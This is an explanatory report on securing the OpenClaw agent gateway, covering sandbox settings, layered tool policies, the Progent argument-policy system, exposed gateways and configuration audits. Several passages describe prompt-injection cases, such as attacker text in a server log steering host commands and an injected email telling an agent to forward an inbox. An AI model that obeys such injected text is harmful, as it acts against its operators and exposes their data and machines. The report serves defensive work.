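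Another setting controls the container's access to the agent's workspace. With `none`, the default, tools get a separate directory. With `ro`, they can read the workspace but not change it, and with `rw` they can read and change it.

The container's other defaults are strict. According to OpenClaw's developers, it has no network connection, a read-only system disk, an ordinary user account and none of the special privileges that Linux calls capabilities. Commands inside it don't inherit the host's environment variables. By contrast, the default sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex let commands read almost the whole machine. On the example server, OpenClaw's container would hold neither the SSH key nor the cloud token, so once turned on, it protects secrets better than either of those sandboxes.

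An operator can weaken the container's isolation with bind mounts, which attach host directories to the container. A mounted directory is writable unless the operator marks it read-only. OpenClaw refuses to mount some directories by default, including `/etc`, the locations of Docker's control socket, and places that usually hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It follows symbolic links (pointers to other paths) before checking, so it also refuses a link that points to `~/.ssh`.

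It also blocks mounting directories outside the agent's workspace. To let the operations agent read the logs in `/var/log`, the engineer has to turn on an override called `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources`, which can't be limited to one directory.

The developers describe the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", a warning that was already on the sandboxing page of 9 January 2026. The sandbox shares the host's kernel, as any container does, and it doesn't cover other agent programs that OpenClaw runs through a protocol called ACP.

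### How the tool policy combines its lists

The tool policy starts from a profile, which is a ready-made allowlist. The code change *feat(tools): add tool profiles and group shorthands* introduced four profiles. The `minimal` profile allows only one tool, which reports the session's status. The `coding` profile covers files, shell commands, sessions and memory, and `messaging` covers sending messages and looking up conversations. The `full` profile has no restrictions and is equivalent to setting no profile.

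Further layers can each have an allowlist and a denylist. One layer applies to all agents, another to a particular agent, and a third only to sandboxed sessions. Layers for particular model providers let an operator give one company's models fewer tools, and a last layer applies to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. Lists can name tools individually or by group. For example, `group:fs` stands for the four file tools `read`, `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`.

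OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* explains how the layers of tool policy combine. A deny entry always overrides an allow entry. If a layer's allowlist has any entries, the layer blocks every tool not on it. A later layer can remove more tools but cannot restore any that an earlier layer removed.

These rules reduce to a short formula. Let T be the set of all tools that OpenClaw has loaded, and let Allowᵢ and Denyᵢ be the lists in layer i. The tools that pass layer i are:

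- Pᵢ = Allowᵢ − Denyᵢ, if Allowᵢ has at least one entry;
- Pᵢ = T − Denyᵢ, if Allowᵢ is empty.

With n layers, the agent can call only the tools that pass every layer, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. The order of the layers doesn't matter. If an agent has its own profile or sandbox tool list, it replaces the corresponding general one before the intersection is computed.

Suppose the engineer has connected an MCP server called `services`, which offers tools to check, restart and remove services on the example machine. The configuration for the operations agent, here called `ops`, might be:

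```json5
{
  tools: {
    profile: "messaging",
    deny: ["group:runtime"],
  },
  agents: {
    entries: {
      ops: {
        tools: {
          allow: ["exec", "message", "services__*"],
          deny: ["services__remove"],
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The `exec` tool runs shell commands and belongs to `group:runtime`. According to OpenClaw's developers, the `messaging` profile also allows tools from configured MCP servers. The following shows what happens to seven of the loaded tools when the sandbox is off.

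| Tool | Passes the profile | Passes the list for all agents | Passes the list for `ops` | Agent can call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `exec` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `message` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `session_status` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `services__status` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `services__restart` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `services__remove` | Yes | Yes | No | No |

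The engineer put `exec` on the agent's own allowlist, perhaps by copying an old configuration, and two other layers still block it.

If an allowlist names only a tool that doesn't exist, the agent has nothing to call, so OpenClaw stops before it sends the model anything and the engineer notices at once. A misspelled name in a denylist leaves the tool available, with no sign that anything is wrong. An empty allowlist is riskier still, because under the formula it restricts nothing. An engineer who deletes the last name, intending to remove the agent's last tool, instead gives the agent every tool that the other layers permit.

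One of the developers' examples seems to conflict with the stated rules. They give a support agent the `messaging` profile and an allowlist containing only `slack`, and describe the result as messaging tools plus Slack. Under the rules, that allowlist should block the other messaging tools. OpenClaw has a separate setting, `alsoAllow`, for adding to a list. The developers also recommend testing directly by sending the agent a message that requires a forbidden tool and checking that the agent can't use that tool.

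Turning on the sandbox adds a layer with its own list of allowed tools. Tools from MCP servers may disappear from sandboxed sessions until the operator adds them to that list. The engineer's operations agent would then be unable to restart anything. OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice lists two remedies for a tool blocked in this way. The first is to turn the sandbox off. The second, allowing the one missing tool, is safer.

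### Denying "write" does not make an agent read-only

A policy based on tool names can't limit what a shell command does. Suppose the engineer wants an agent that can inspect the project without changing it, and denies `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` but allows `exec` so that the agent can search files. The agent can still overwrite a file with `echo "" > config.yml` or delete the whole project with `rm -rf`. The configuration looks read-only because it denies every tool whose name suggests writing.

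If the agent doesn't need a shell, the remedy is an allowlist containing only `read`. OpenClaw's version also denies the shell and editing tools by name. These denials are redundant at first, but they still block those tools if someone later widens the allowlist. Sandboxing this agent is still worthwhile, because a read-only agent on the host may be able to read the SSH key and repeat it in a chat. Sandboxing limits `read` to the sandbox's files.

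An agent that does need a shell has to get its read-only limit from the sandbox:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      sandbox: { mode: "all", workspaceAccess: "ro" },
    },
  },
  tools: {
    allow: ["read", "exec", "process"],
    deny: ["write", "edit", "apply_patch"],
    elevated: { enabled: false },
  },
}
```

The agent can run any command, but the kernel blocks changes to the workspace because the container mounts it read-only. The last setting matters because elevated commands would run outside the container. A writable bind mount, or a per-agent setting that overrides the general sandbox setting, would also undo the protection.

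Other tools do more than their names suggest. The `browser` tool can operate websites the user is already logged in to, so an agent without any file-writing tool might still delete a database through the cloud provider's control panel. The `coding` profile excludes it for that reason. The `gateway` tool calls for the same caution because the flaw Rapid7 described let a manipulated model use it to change protected settings.

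### The exception for commands on the host

Some jobs can't be done from inside a container. A shell there has its own view of the machine's processes and can't normally restart a service on the host. For such jobs, an authorised person can turn on elevated mode by sending `/elevated on`. The agent's shell commands then run outside the sandbox, though they may still need approval. The command `/elevated full` also skips those approvals for the session.

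The operator controls this exception with an on-off setting and a list of senders who may use it. Elevated mode applies only to shell commands and can't restore a tool that the policy denies. If the sandbox is off, elevated mode has almost no effect because commands already run on the host.

The sender list identifies the person in the chat, but not where the text that leads the model to choose a command came from. Suppose the engineer is on the list, turns on elevated mode to repair the web server and asks the agent to read the error log. Anyone on the internet can put text into the log by requesting an odd address from the website. If that text misleads the model, its next command runs on the host with the engineer's permissions. A narrow restart tool, like the one in the configuration above, gets the service running without exposing the host to this attack.

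### Rules about arguments: Progent

OpenClaw's policy can allow or block `services__restart`, but can't allow it only for the website. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system that can make this distinction. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For the operations agent, a rule could allow a restart when the service is `web` or `worker`. The software checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches none. The agent normally receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way to finish the task.

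Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, and proposes updates as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, another update limits posts to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes allowing `send_email`, Progent holds the change for approval.

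The software holds a policy change for approval if the new policy would allow any call that the current one blocks. Let C(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if C(P′) ⊆ C(P). An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, checks this condition.

Progent reduced the success rate of injected instructions on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. The agents' success rate on their ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

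In the `tool_filter` defence, a model picks the tools that a task needs and removes the rest. On AgentDojo it let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to `tool_filter` allowing or blocking whole tools without checking their arguments. Progent can also revise its policy partway through a task, which may explain some of the difference. Arguments probably still explain much of it, because Progent reduced successful attacks to 2.5% even with these updates switched off.

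The headline figures don't test the guarantee about approval, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well a language model drafts the rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed this review, which is far less work than approving every command.

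*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies, and malicious text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver protects against the second problem only if the approver refuses the bad update, and the tester study described earlier gives little reason to expect that approvers will.

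The main experiments also used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. With no defence, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the newer Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. The absolute benefit is smaller with a more resistant model, but Progent still cut the attack success rate by over 90%.

Argument rules suit the operations agent better than the coding agent. Software can compare a single value, such as a service name or an email recipient, with a list, but the argument to a shell tool is a whole program, and rules that match its text have the same weaknesses as the approval rules of 2025. One version of Progent works as a proxy, so users can add it without changing their agent. However, it can't protect tools built into the agent, and a coding agent's shell is often one of them.

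OpenClaw has a few settings that limit what a particular tool can do. In one of its example configurations, a family chat agent can send messages only within the current conversation. Pirch and colleagues got all four of their test agents to send unwanted messages, a problem this restriction addresses.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OpenClaw Foundation, which now looks after the project, released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. The default sandbox mode is still `off`, but operators can now require a sandbox for particular people. If an operator gives guests a role with this requirement, every session a guest creates runs in a sandbox, whatever the agent's general mode. Elevated mode can't bypass it. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* explains that if the sandbox can't start, the commands don't run. In the same situation, Claude Code runs them without a sandbox by default.

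An administrator can also turn off optional sandboxing for a single chat. This is better than turning it off for every chat to solve one problem, but the setting persists across restarts, so a temporary exception can remain in place after it is no longer needed.

The release also introduced shared sessions, in which several people can watch or direct the same agent. The developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The installer now blocks any network installation that would accept unauthenticated connections.

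### A policy from the start: NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox managed by OpenShell, another NVIDIA program. The install command creates the sandbox and applies a baseline policy, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* The policy restricts network access and file writes, and routes every request to the language model through OpenShell's gateway. The kernel enforces the limits through Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces.

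According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH keys*, the agent runs under an ordinary account and can write only to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, which discards its input. System directories such as `/etc` and `/usr` are read-only. The agent can't change these file limits while it runs, so a manipulated model can't remove them by editing a setting.

NemoClaw also puts OpenClaw itself inside the sandbox, whereas OpenClaw's own sandbox contains only the tools and leaves the gateway on the host. Under NemoClaw, an attacker who exploits a flaw in OpenClaw still has to escape the sandbox to reach the engineer's home directory. OpenClaw can use an OpenShell sandbox for its tools alone, and its developers maintain that OpenClaw "does not need to be wrapped in one."

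The tests by Pirch and colleagues give some support to the stricter design, since NemoClaw resisted most of the sandbox attacks that succeeded against OpenClaw. But it was no better at preventing unwanted messages. A baseline policy can block writes to system directories for everyone, but it can't specify whom each agent should message.

### The argument over defaults

OpenClaw's permissive defaults partly reflect its origins. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, describes it in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* as one person's proof of concept that favoured functionality and ease of use over security. But there is a case for keeping setup easy, because a newcomer who must install Docker and write a tool list before sending a message may give up. Announcing version 2.0, OpenClaw's developers said they had cut or postponed much of the configuration so that people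 could reach a first conversation sooner.

Access also makes these agents useful. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes them "more fun and interesting" as well as more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier, and they are more productive as a result. Restrictive containers can also interfere with ordinary work. Mark Cavage, Docker's president, points out that agents often start by installing packages or changing files, and OpenClaw's default container has no network access for installing packages.

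The case against is that defaults matter most to people who know little about them. Shea-Blymyer doubts that most average users will fully understand the security problems. TechRadar says OpenClaw is not safe in its default state. Even careful users can't remove all the risk. Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security adviser, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that no perfectly secure set-up exists.

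The United Nations University considers OpenClaw's single-user design correct for a personal assistant on someone's own machine but a security failure across an organisation. A person with backups and a spare laptop may reasonably accept the default. The example company can't accept it on its server, because the server holds a key to its other machines and several people can message the agent.

The case for a sandbox by default is stronger for gateways of that kind, because a beginner may not know there is a sandbox to turn on, and an expert can turn it off with a single setting. Codex shows that an agent can start with a sandbox and still be practical, but a coding agent is easier to sandbox because most of its work stays in one project directory. A personal assistant may need email, calendars and files from all over the machine.

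OpenClaw's `non-main` mode would be a reasonable compromise as a default. It would put group chats in a container and leave the owner's main session unchanged. The obstacle is that in July 2026 the sandbox needed Docker and a container image that many users had to build themselves, and sandboxed commands failed until they did.

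## January to March 2026: agent gateways left open to the internet

A tool policy and a sandbox limit what an agent does with a request, but the gateway's network settings determine who can send one. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, now OpenClaw's security adviser, searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. He found OpenClaw control panels that strangers could open. Within weeks, security companies were reporting tens of thousands of gateways exposed to the internet. Many headline writers treated every one of these gateways as if it had no password.

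### Loopback, open interfaces and containers

OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections on a single port, 18789 by default. The same port serves the control panel, a web page for talking to the agent, reading its history and changing its settings.

A program that listens on a port also listens on a particular network address. If that address is loopback, `127.0.0.1`, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is `0.0.0.0`, which stands for every network interface, anyone who can reach the machine can connect. That usually means the household for a laptop behind a home router, and the whole internet for a rented server with a public address, unless a firewall blocks the port.

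The simplest mistake is to change one setting, `gateway.bind`, from `loopback` to `lan`. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now starts on a non-loopback address only if the operator has configured a login method.

Containers cause the same problem in a less obvious way. The host can't reach a gateway that listens only on its container's own loopback address. The gateway therefore usually listens on all of the container's interfaces, and Docker publishes its port on the host. However, the common option `-p 18789:18789` publishes the port on all of the host's interfaces too.

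Many Linux servers use a firewall tool called `ufw`, but a `ufw` rule that blocks incoming connections may never apply to a published container port, because traffic to that port passes through Docker's own forwarding rules. OpenClaw's documentation provides rules for `DOCKER-USER`, a list that the system checks before Docker's rules. It also recommends scanning the server's public address to see which ports accept connections. On the example server, the engineer could avoid the problem by publishing the port only on the host's loopback address, with `-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789`.

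### How a proxy made strangers look local

O'Reilly's main finding was that some gateways were open to the internet even though they correctly listened only on loopback. The cause was a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts visitors' requests and forwards them to another program. People use reverse proxies to get encrypted connections and an ordinary web address.

Suppose the engineer wants to open the control panel from home. The gateway has no password, because until now only programs on the server could connect to it. The engineer installs nginx, a common proxy, on the same server and has it forward requests for `agent.example.com` to `127.0.0.1:18789`. Then a stranger visits that address:

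1. The stranger's browser connects to nginx from `203.0.113.7`.
2. Nginx opens a second connection, to the gateway. Both programs are on the server, so this connection comes from `127.0.0.1`.
3. The gateway checks whether the connection is local. It is, so the gateway approves it without further checks.
4. The stranger sees the control panel, with the same powers as the engineer.

Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports O'Reilly's explanation that trusting local connections suits a developer working on one machine, but that every connection looks local behind an nginx or Caddy proxy.

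A proxy can report the visitor's real address in a line attached to the request, usually the `X-Forwarded-For` header. Any visitor can write this header too, so the gateway can't safely accept it from every source. OpenClaw's `gateway.trustedProxies` setting lists the proxies whose headers the gateway may accept, but the operator has to fill in that list.

*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traced the repair through OpenClaw's version history. A change on 26 January made the gateway stop treating a connection as local if it carried a forwarding header from a proxy not on the list. If the proxy adds no header, a stranger's connection still looks local. A second change that day largely covered this gap by requiring a password or token. Before then, a gateway with neither had let everyone in.

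For the example server, the safe settings are:

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    trustedProxies: ["127.0.0.1"],
    auth: { mode: "token", token: "a-long-random-value" },
  },
}
```

The proxy needs one line as well:

```nginx
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $remote_addr;
```

This line replaces any header text the visitor sent with the address that connected to nginx. A widely used alternative, `$proxy_add_x_forwarded_for`, keeps the visitor's text and adds the real address after it, so a stranger could put `127.0.0.1` at the front, and the gateway might accept it as the visitor's address.

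Current versions of OpenClaw also handle the original mistake better. If the gateway uses a token or password and the engineer forgets to list a proxy that runs on the same machine, the gateway rejects the proxy's requests with an error. The engineer's control panel then stops working, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

The engineer may not need a proxy. An SSH tunnel carries the connection over the server's existing remote login, and Tailscale Serve makes the panel available only to devices on a private network. Both leave the gateway listening only on loopback.

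### Was the default open?

Published accounts disagree about where OpenClaw listens by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a gateway that listens on loopback. Constantinescu (2026) reports findings from the security company SecurityScorecard in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, and says that OpenClaw listens on all interfaces unless the operator restricts it.

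OpenClaw's documentation resolves most of the conflict. *Configuration — gateway* gives loopback as the default, and *Security* says that container images are a deliberate exception. The OpenClaw Docker guide says that its setup script selects `lan` so that a browser on the host can reach the gateway. Censys is therefore right about ordinary installations, and the claim that the gateway listens on all interfaces is true only of containers.

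These pages describe recent versions, but the release history suggests that the same was true in January. Fogel and Cohen list seven security changes between 13 and 26 January, and none of them alters the listening address. The login default did change. A gateway on loopback with no password was tolerable, but it became dangerous once someone put a proxy in front of it.

The ports where scanners found OpenClaw also suggest that the default listening setting explains only part of the exposure. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, found 47.3% of control panels on port 18789, 30.1% on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443. The last two are the standard ports for websites. OpenClaw uses neither by default, so the operators of these gateways had probably set up a proxy or chosen the port themselves. Of 2,500 addresses that Hunt.io examined more closely, 98.6% belonged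 to cloud or hosting companies, so most of these operators had rented a server, presumably to reach the agent from elsewhere.

### What the scanners counted

Internet-wide scanners connect to huge numbers of addresses and store the replies. Researchers can find OpenClaw control panels without logging in to any of them by searching these replies for something distinctive, such as the panel's title.

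*Moltbot Unmasked* (2026), by Modat, another scanning company, shows how much the count of exposed gateways depends on the search method. Modat found 1,487 hosts that announced an OpenClaw gateway through mDNS, a protocol for finding services on a local network, but only 88 of them had a control panel that outsiders could open. A separate search for control panels found 635.

SecurityScorecard produced the largest early counts. It first found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The table lists the main counts from the first weeks.

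| Date in 2026 | Source | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Control panels found over the web | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Pages with either of those titles or "OpenClaw Control" | 17,590 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, via Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
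| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, via Constantinescu | Internet-facing instances | Over 135,000 |

Some of the growth was real. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 instances to more than 21,000 in under a week as OpenClaw became popular. But three days later Hunt.io found fewer panels than Censys had, even though it searched for an additional title, so counts from different scanners can differ by thousands.

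The jump from 40,214 to more than 135,000 is harder to attribute to new users, because Constantinescu writes that the lower counts had appeared the same day. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the first 24 hours of scanning found more than 40,000 instances and the total kept rising, which the company attributes to adoption. Adoption probably contributed, but scanning more of the internet would also find more gateways that were already there.

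An "instance" is also not necessarily a separate machine. SecurityScorecard's first count averages 1.4 instances per address. A scanner could count one gateway twice if it answers both directly on port 18789 and through a proxy on port 443.

### Four meanings of "exposed"

The counts above show only that the gateways were reachable, and a reachable gateway may still require a password. Censys found that most of the 21,639 instances it counted required a token before a visitor could view or use them. Pluto Security's *Moltbot(Clawdbot) in the Wild* examined hundreds of gateways and found that most appeared to have a login configured.

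O'Reilly checked how some of the panels he found responded to a visitor without a password. HackingPassion reports that eight were completely open, so a visitor could run commands and read the configuration, 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. The completely open share was therefore at most 8 in 55, or about 15%, and counting the in-between cases would lower it. The sample was small and not random, but the result is very different from HKU ITS's notice *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, which called more than 900 gateways "unauthenticated".

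A third claim is that a gateway runs a version with a known flaw. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its first 40,214 instances, or 32%, as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine from elsewhere. It later gave the share as 35.4%. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses, and dividing the first number by the second also gives 35.4%. If SecurityScorecard calculated its figure this way, the result isn't the share of either instances or addresses that were vulnerable. Hunt.io described all of its more than 17,500 panels as vulnerable, although a page title doesn't show which version is running.

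The fourth claim, that someone has already broken in, has the least evidence. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the first 40,214 instances (1.4%) to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that the intruders used OpenClaw. They may have broken into a machine before its owner installed the agent, or the address may have belonged to someone else at the time.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the instances SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable. A comment on a Hacker News post by kykeonaut quotes a claim that 63% of more than 135,000 instances have no authentication. Because the percentages match, someone may have confused running a vulnerable version with having no password. The second claim is hard to believe because Censys found that most panels required a token.

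### What an intruder gains

Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security set up a decoy gateway to see who would attack it. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more capable ones ignored the model and sent requests directly to the gateway. In one session, the attacker checked whether the gateway was real, listed its agents and conversations, and then requested its configuration.

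In the January code, the `config.get` request returned the configuration with its secrets in plain text, including keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the gateway's own password, and tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack. Another request, `chat.history`, returned the stored conversations. O'Reilly had obtained the same kinds of data from unprotected control panels. An intruder with the chat tokens can send messages in the owner's name until the owner replaces them, even after the owner closes the gateway.

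Running commands on a gateway is harder than reading its data. Some attackers sent commands such as `whoami` to the decoy, but they used a request that the gateway doesn't support, so the commands would have failed on a real one. Fogel and Cohen think these requests came from a toolkit written for a different product. An intruder with the owner's access, however, can ask the agent to run a command. Current versions also have a terminal in the control panel, on by default for administrators. It opens a shell on the host, with the gateway's environment variables, unless the agent's sandbox mode is `all`.

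Neither a tool policy nor a sandbox around the tools would protect the gateway on the example server. The policy filters only the model's tool calls, and the gateway answers a `config.get` request itself, without calling the model. The stranger therefore gets the Slack token however strict the policy is.

The sandbox fails for a similar reason, since the gateway runs outside it and needs the chat and model credentials to work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) concludes that an attacker who controls the gateway can reach every component it connects. The control panel can also change settings, so an intruder may be able to loosen the policy or turn off the sandbox before asking the agent for anything. Even a sandbox around the gateway, such as NemoClaw's, doesn't hide the gateway's stored conversations from an intruder.

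The gateway's token needs as much care as an administrator's password. OpenClaw warns that anyone who uses the shared token with the gateway's web interface gets full operator access, even if the request specifies narrower permissions. The engineer therefore can't use this token to give a colleague permission only to restart the website. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

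### Updates and settings are separate jobs

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 that correct network settings don't fix. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), OpenClaw took a gateway address from a link that the user opened, connected to it without asking and sent the user's token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and persuade a user to click it. The user's browser sends the token, so the leak can happen even if the gateway listens only on loopback and has a strong password. Updating to version 2026.1.29 or later fixes the flaw.

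But after updating, the engineer still has to check whether a container port was published on purpose and replace any token that has already leaked. An update may also be needed to make an existing setting work. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), dated 26 March, describes a flaw in gateways that already had `trustedProxies` configured. They could accept a forged local address in a forwarding header as the visitor's own, so even engineers who had set up the proxy correctly in January needed the new version in March.

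*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. The largest numbers concerned the gateway's connection interface and the channels that receive messages.

### Later counts and exposed tool servers

*ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of about 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable. It attributes the exposure to Docker mistakes, cloud installations and users' own choices. The newest count is much lower, at more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels. That figure is based on Censys data and appears in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 13 October.

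The two figures come from different counts and probably measure different things, so they don't show that nine in ten gateways disappeared over the summer. Censys's own January figure is a better comparison. Measured against it, the number of reachable panels appears to have grown about two and a half times, although Censys may have changed its search between the two counts.

People also leave MCP servers reachable from the internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports four rounds of measurement in July 2026. More than 21,000 servers were detectable on the internet, but the researchers confirmed only 640 as production servers and tested 414 of those. They found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting.

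Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers may have checked a key or password instead, so the share without any login could be lower. The 687 tools on the confirmed servers that could run shell commands without access controls are more worrying. Between two consecutive rounds, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so a list of exposed servers is soon out of date.

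An open MCP server lets a stranger bypass the agent. On the example server, OpenClaw's policy denies the operations agent the `services__remove` tool, but only the gateway enforces that rule, not the `services` program. If `services` accepted unauthenticated connections from the internet, a stranger could call its remove function directly and take down the company's website.

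## 2026: configuration audits after every change

OpenClaw's audit command, `openclaw security audit`, can find many of the mistakes behind the open gateways of early 2026 just by reading a settings file. In February 2026, OpenClaw's documentation already advised users to run it regularly.

### What the audit reads and reports

The command reads OpenClaw's settings and the permissions on its files, compares them with a list of known mistakes and reports a finding for each match. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists about 120 kinds of finding. Each has a fixed identifier, such as `gateway.bind_no_auth`, and a severity of `info`, `warn` or `critical`. The list also explains why each finding matters and identifies the setting or file to change.

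The severity of a finding can depend on the rest of the configuration. If a gateway's web interface has no login, the audit may report only a warning when other machines can't reach the gateway, but a critical finding when they can.

A plain audit doesn't contact the gateway or load any plugins, according to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*. It changes nothing, so an operator can run it as often as they like.

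The `--deep` option also tries to connect to the running gateway, runs any checks that plugins supply, and scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns. The scan covers at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. OpenClaw warns the operator if a scan stops early, but the limits are public, so an attacker could put malicious code in an oversized file.

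The `--fix` option restricts OpenClaw's files and directories to the account that owns them and changes common "open" group-chat settings to an allowlist. It doesn't replace passwords or tokens, disable tools, remove plugins or change who can reach the gateway over the network, so a gateway that anyone on the internet can use stays open. Only 15 of the roughly 120 listed findings have an automatic fix, and all 15 concern file permissions. OpenClaw's developers say they kept the option narrow on purpose. One likely reason is that tightening file permissions seldom breaks anything, whereas changing the listening address could lock the operator out.

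The `--json` option produces the report in a form that other programs can read, which makes it possible to compare runs.

### The main kinds of check

The table gives examples from five families of checks.

| Family | Finding | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | `fs.config.perms_world_readable` | Critical | Every account on the machine can read the configuration, including any tokens in it |
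| File permissions | `fs.synced_dir` | Warning | Settings or stored data are in a folder that a service such as Dropbox copies elsewhere |
| Gateway | `gateway.bind_no_auth` | Critical | The gateway accepts connections from other machines without a password or token |
| Gateway | `gateway.token_too_short` | Warning | The token has fewer than 24 characters |
| Sandbox | `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` | Critical | The container has access to system files, credentials or Docker's control socket |
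| Command execution | `tools.exec.allowlist_interpreter_without_strict_inline_eval` | Warning | An approved interpreter can run code typed into the command without a new approval |
| Plugins | `plugins.extensions_no_allowlist` | Warning | The operator has installed plugins but not listed which ones may load |
| Plugins | `plugins.installs_version_drift` | Warning | The installed plugin differs from the recorded version |

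The file checks test whether other accounts have access. On the example server, the configuration file passes if only `dev` can read it. But the coding agent also runs as `dev`, so it can read the file and any gateway token stored there. The audit can't detect that the engineer considers the two agents separate. Running the gateway from its own account would let the file permissions restrict the coding agent.

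The command-execution checks also reflect the developers' view of what is normal. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent run commands on the host without approval, and its *Security trust model* calls this an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. The audit flags this level of access as `tools.exec.security_full_configured`, which *Running the security audit* describes as a broad warning, not proof of a bug. An operator who treats every warning as an error will flag many settings that OpenClaw's developers recommend for some users.

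### Why combinations matter

Many settings are dangerous only in combination. An open chat group is fine if the agent in it can only answer questions, and giving the agent a shell may be acceptable if only the engineer can message it. If the group is open and the agent has a shell, anyone in the group can ask it to run a command.

The audit reports `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` when people the operator hasn't approved can message the agent, the agent has tools that run commands or handle files, and no sandbox or workspace limit contains those tools. Changing any one of these conditions breaks the path from a stranger's message to the host.

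A check that looks at one setting at a time would have to warn about no agents with a shell or all of them, which would make the few dangerous cases hard to find. A check that looks at settings together can give no warning when an engineer's agent has a shell but is private, and report a critical problem when someone opens the chat to other people.

The audit also reports a higher risk when a model with at most 300 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) has web or browser tools and no sandbox. Smaller models are often easier to mislead, but size is only a rough indicator. The attacks by Pirch and colleagues mostly worked on GPT-5.5 too, so the absence of this finding isn't evidence that a model resists prompt injection.

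No audit can cover every combination of settings, so the developers have to pick the ones they think matter. With 50 settings there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and checking pairs isn't enough for the open-group check, which needs three conditions.

### How drift gets into a configuration

Drift is hard to spot by reading the settings because the file often looks stricter than the system is. Suppose the engineer writes:

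```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
      sandbox: {
        mode: "off",
        docker: { network: "none" },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The `docker` line describes a container without network access, but `mode: "off"` means no tool runs in it, so shell commands run on the host and use its network. The audit reports such leftover settings as `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`.

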